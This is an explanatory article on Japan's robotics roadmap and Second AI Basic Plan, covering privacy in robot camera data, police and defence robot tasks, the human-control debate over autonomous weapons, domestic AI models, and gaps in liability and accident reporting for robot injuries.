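Robots need cameras to find their way, and the government wants to use the recordings to train better models. In a hotel, those recordings may include guests' faces and the insides of their rooms. The ministries acknowledge in the roadmap that there are no proper rules for such accidental recordings. They promise to clarify who is responsible, whom guests can contact after a leak and how compensation should work. For care robots, they will consider guidelines on personal information, and they want to develop systems that process sensitive images inside the home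 instead of sending them elsewhere.

Parliament has made it easier to use personal data for AI. A 2026 amendment to the personal information law lets organisations share personal data without the person's consent if the recipients use it only for AI development or similar work that counts as producing statistics. It also introduces penalties for breaking these conditions. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists the detailed regulations as still to come.

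Those details will matter a lot to care-home residents. To train a care robot, a developer needs videos of people struggling to get out of bed, but few people would want strangers to watch them doing that. Asking for consent is difficult when a resident has dementia, so there is a case for an exception. But the exception would be much easier to defend if homes had to blur faces, limit how long anyone keeps the video and let families refuse.

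The strategy's data protections, such as closed networks, access controls and limits on transfers, mainly help companies keep valuable data from leaking. The ministries propose no specific protections for employees, although a robot that records a shop all day also records how quickly each worker fills the shelves. An employer could use these recordings to judge staff as well as to train robots.

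### Police and defence robots

The roadmap's tasks for police and defence are mostly about moving, looking and carrying.

| | By about 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Patrols, decontamination, gathering information, helping with search and rescue | Bomb disposal, collecting dangerous substances, crowd control, street patrols that look for particular people |
| Defence | Guarding bases by patrol, storing and loading supplies, short-distance transport, searching disaster areas | Maintenance, dangerous work, long-distance transport, supporting troops, rescue |

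None of these tasks involves firing a weapon. Several would keep people out of danger, and it is hard to object to sending a robot into a building contaminated with nerve gas.

The ministries say much less about what the robots must not do. For defence, they write that Japan needs to clarify the position under domestic and international law and take a balanced approach to humanitarian and security concerns. They do not require a person to approve the use of force. Japan has told the United Nations that it does not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. The ministries could easily have repeated that commitment in the roadmap. It is especially relevant there because the defence ministry wants research with both civilian and military uses, and a robot that patrols a base with a camera could later be fitted with a gun.

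Human Rights Watch and other members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign want a treaty that requires meaningful human control over the use of force. They argue that a machine cannot understand the value of a life and that it would be unclear whom to hold responsible for an unlawful killing. Supporters of military AI reply that better sensors could reduce mistakes and that rivals will develop autonomous weapons anyway. Although this dispute is about weapons in general rather than Japan's supply robots, it shows why a list of harmless tasks does not replace a rule.

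Police robots raise the same issue at home. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman by detonating explosives on a bomb-disposal robot, a type also included in Japan's roadmap. The ministries promise rules on when police may deploy robots, who commands them and how they preserve evidence, but they do not mention the use of force. They want patrol robots to detect suspicious behaviour and eventually search for individuals, but they discuss privacy only briefly and in other fields. Their most specific concern about patrols is fake police robots, which they plan to counter by telling the public what real ones look like.

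### The second AI Basic Plan

The cabinet replaced its first AI Basic Plan after less than seven months because AI agents had advanced quickly. It wants Japan to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and to reorganise companies and public offices around AI. The new plan keeps the first plan's four broad headings.

The plan prioritises physical AI and "vertical AI", which specialises in one industry, such as finance or shipbuilding. For example, a vertical system in a shipyard might record how experienced welders make decisions, and a robot could later use that knowledge to weld. Offices and factories are already starting to use vertical AI, so the government hopes it will produce useful data before capable robots are common.

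The cabinet supports domestic models because it thinks Japan should avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company". It wants robot foundation models and the multimodal model that Noetra is building. It also wants "open" AI sovereignty, by which it means working with friendly countries, using several models and keeping services running if one supplier cuts Japan off. About 180,000 government employees already have access to the state's own AI system, Gennai (spelled "GENAI" in the English translation). The cabinet wants Gennai to use more Japanese models, which would give their developers an early customer.

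Under the plan, the Cabinet Office wants Japan to be a centre for trustworthy AI, including models with openly available weights, and to sell AI to developing countries. This fits awkwardly with Noetra's commission, which is to supply its weights inside Japan. The government may be able to pursue both aims with different models, but it has not said which ones it would share abroad.

To manage risks, the cabinet proposes "responsible agile governance", which combines changes to the law, technical controls and better management inside organisations. For the lunch robot, this could mean a clearer liability rule, a reliable emergency stop and a named employee in charge of the machine. The government will collect reports of AI incidents centrally, use them to review laws and guidelines, and revise the plan every year. This is a reasonable way to regulate a fast-changing technology if the reviews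 lead to decisions.

The cabinet also wants people to remain responsible for decisions, and distinguishes between approving each action an AI takes and supervising the whole process. A care home could not save much labour if someone had to approve every move its robot made, so supervision is more realistic. The government has not said which robot tasks would need approval of each action.

### What binds robot makers, and what is missing

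The Basic Plan gives instructions to ministries, not companies. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires companies to cooperate with government policy but has no fines, and the government's December 2025 guideline under it is voluntary. Robot makers and their customers face firmer obligations under older laws on workplace safety, product liability, radio equipment and traffic. If the ministries carry out their proposal, makers will also need the new certificate to sell to subsidised customers.

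This approach avoids burdening a young industry with detailed AI rules that may soon be out of date. It works less well for physical injuries. In the plan, the cabinet lists hacking, copyright, unemployment, unclear responsibility and chains of malfunctions among the growing risks of AI, but doesn't mention robots hurting people.

Even very safe robots would cause many accidents at the scale Japan intends. If 700,000 care robots each worked eight hours a day and injured someone once in a million hours, there would be about 2,000 injuries a year. Many of those robots might run the same model, so a fault that appeared after an update could affect thousands of homes at once. Neither the Act nor the plan requires companies to report robot accidents to a national body or gives any authority the power to withdraw a dangerous model from every robot that uses it.
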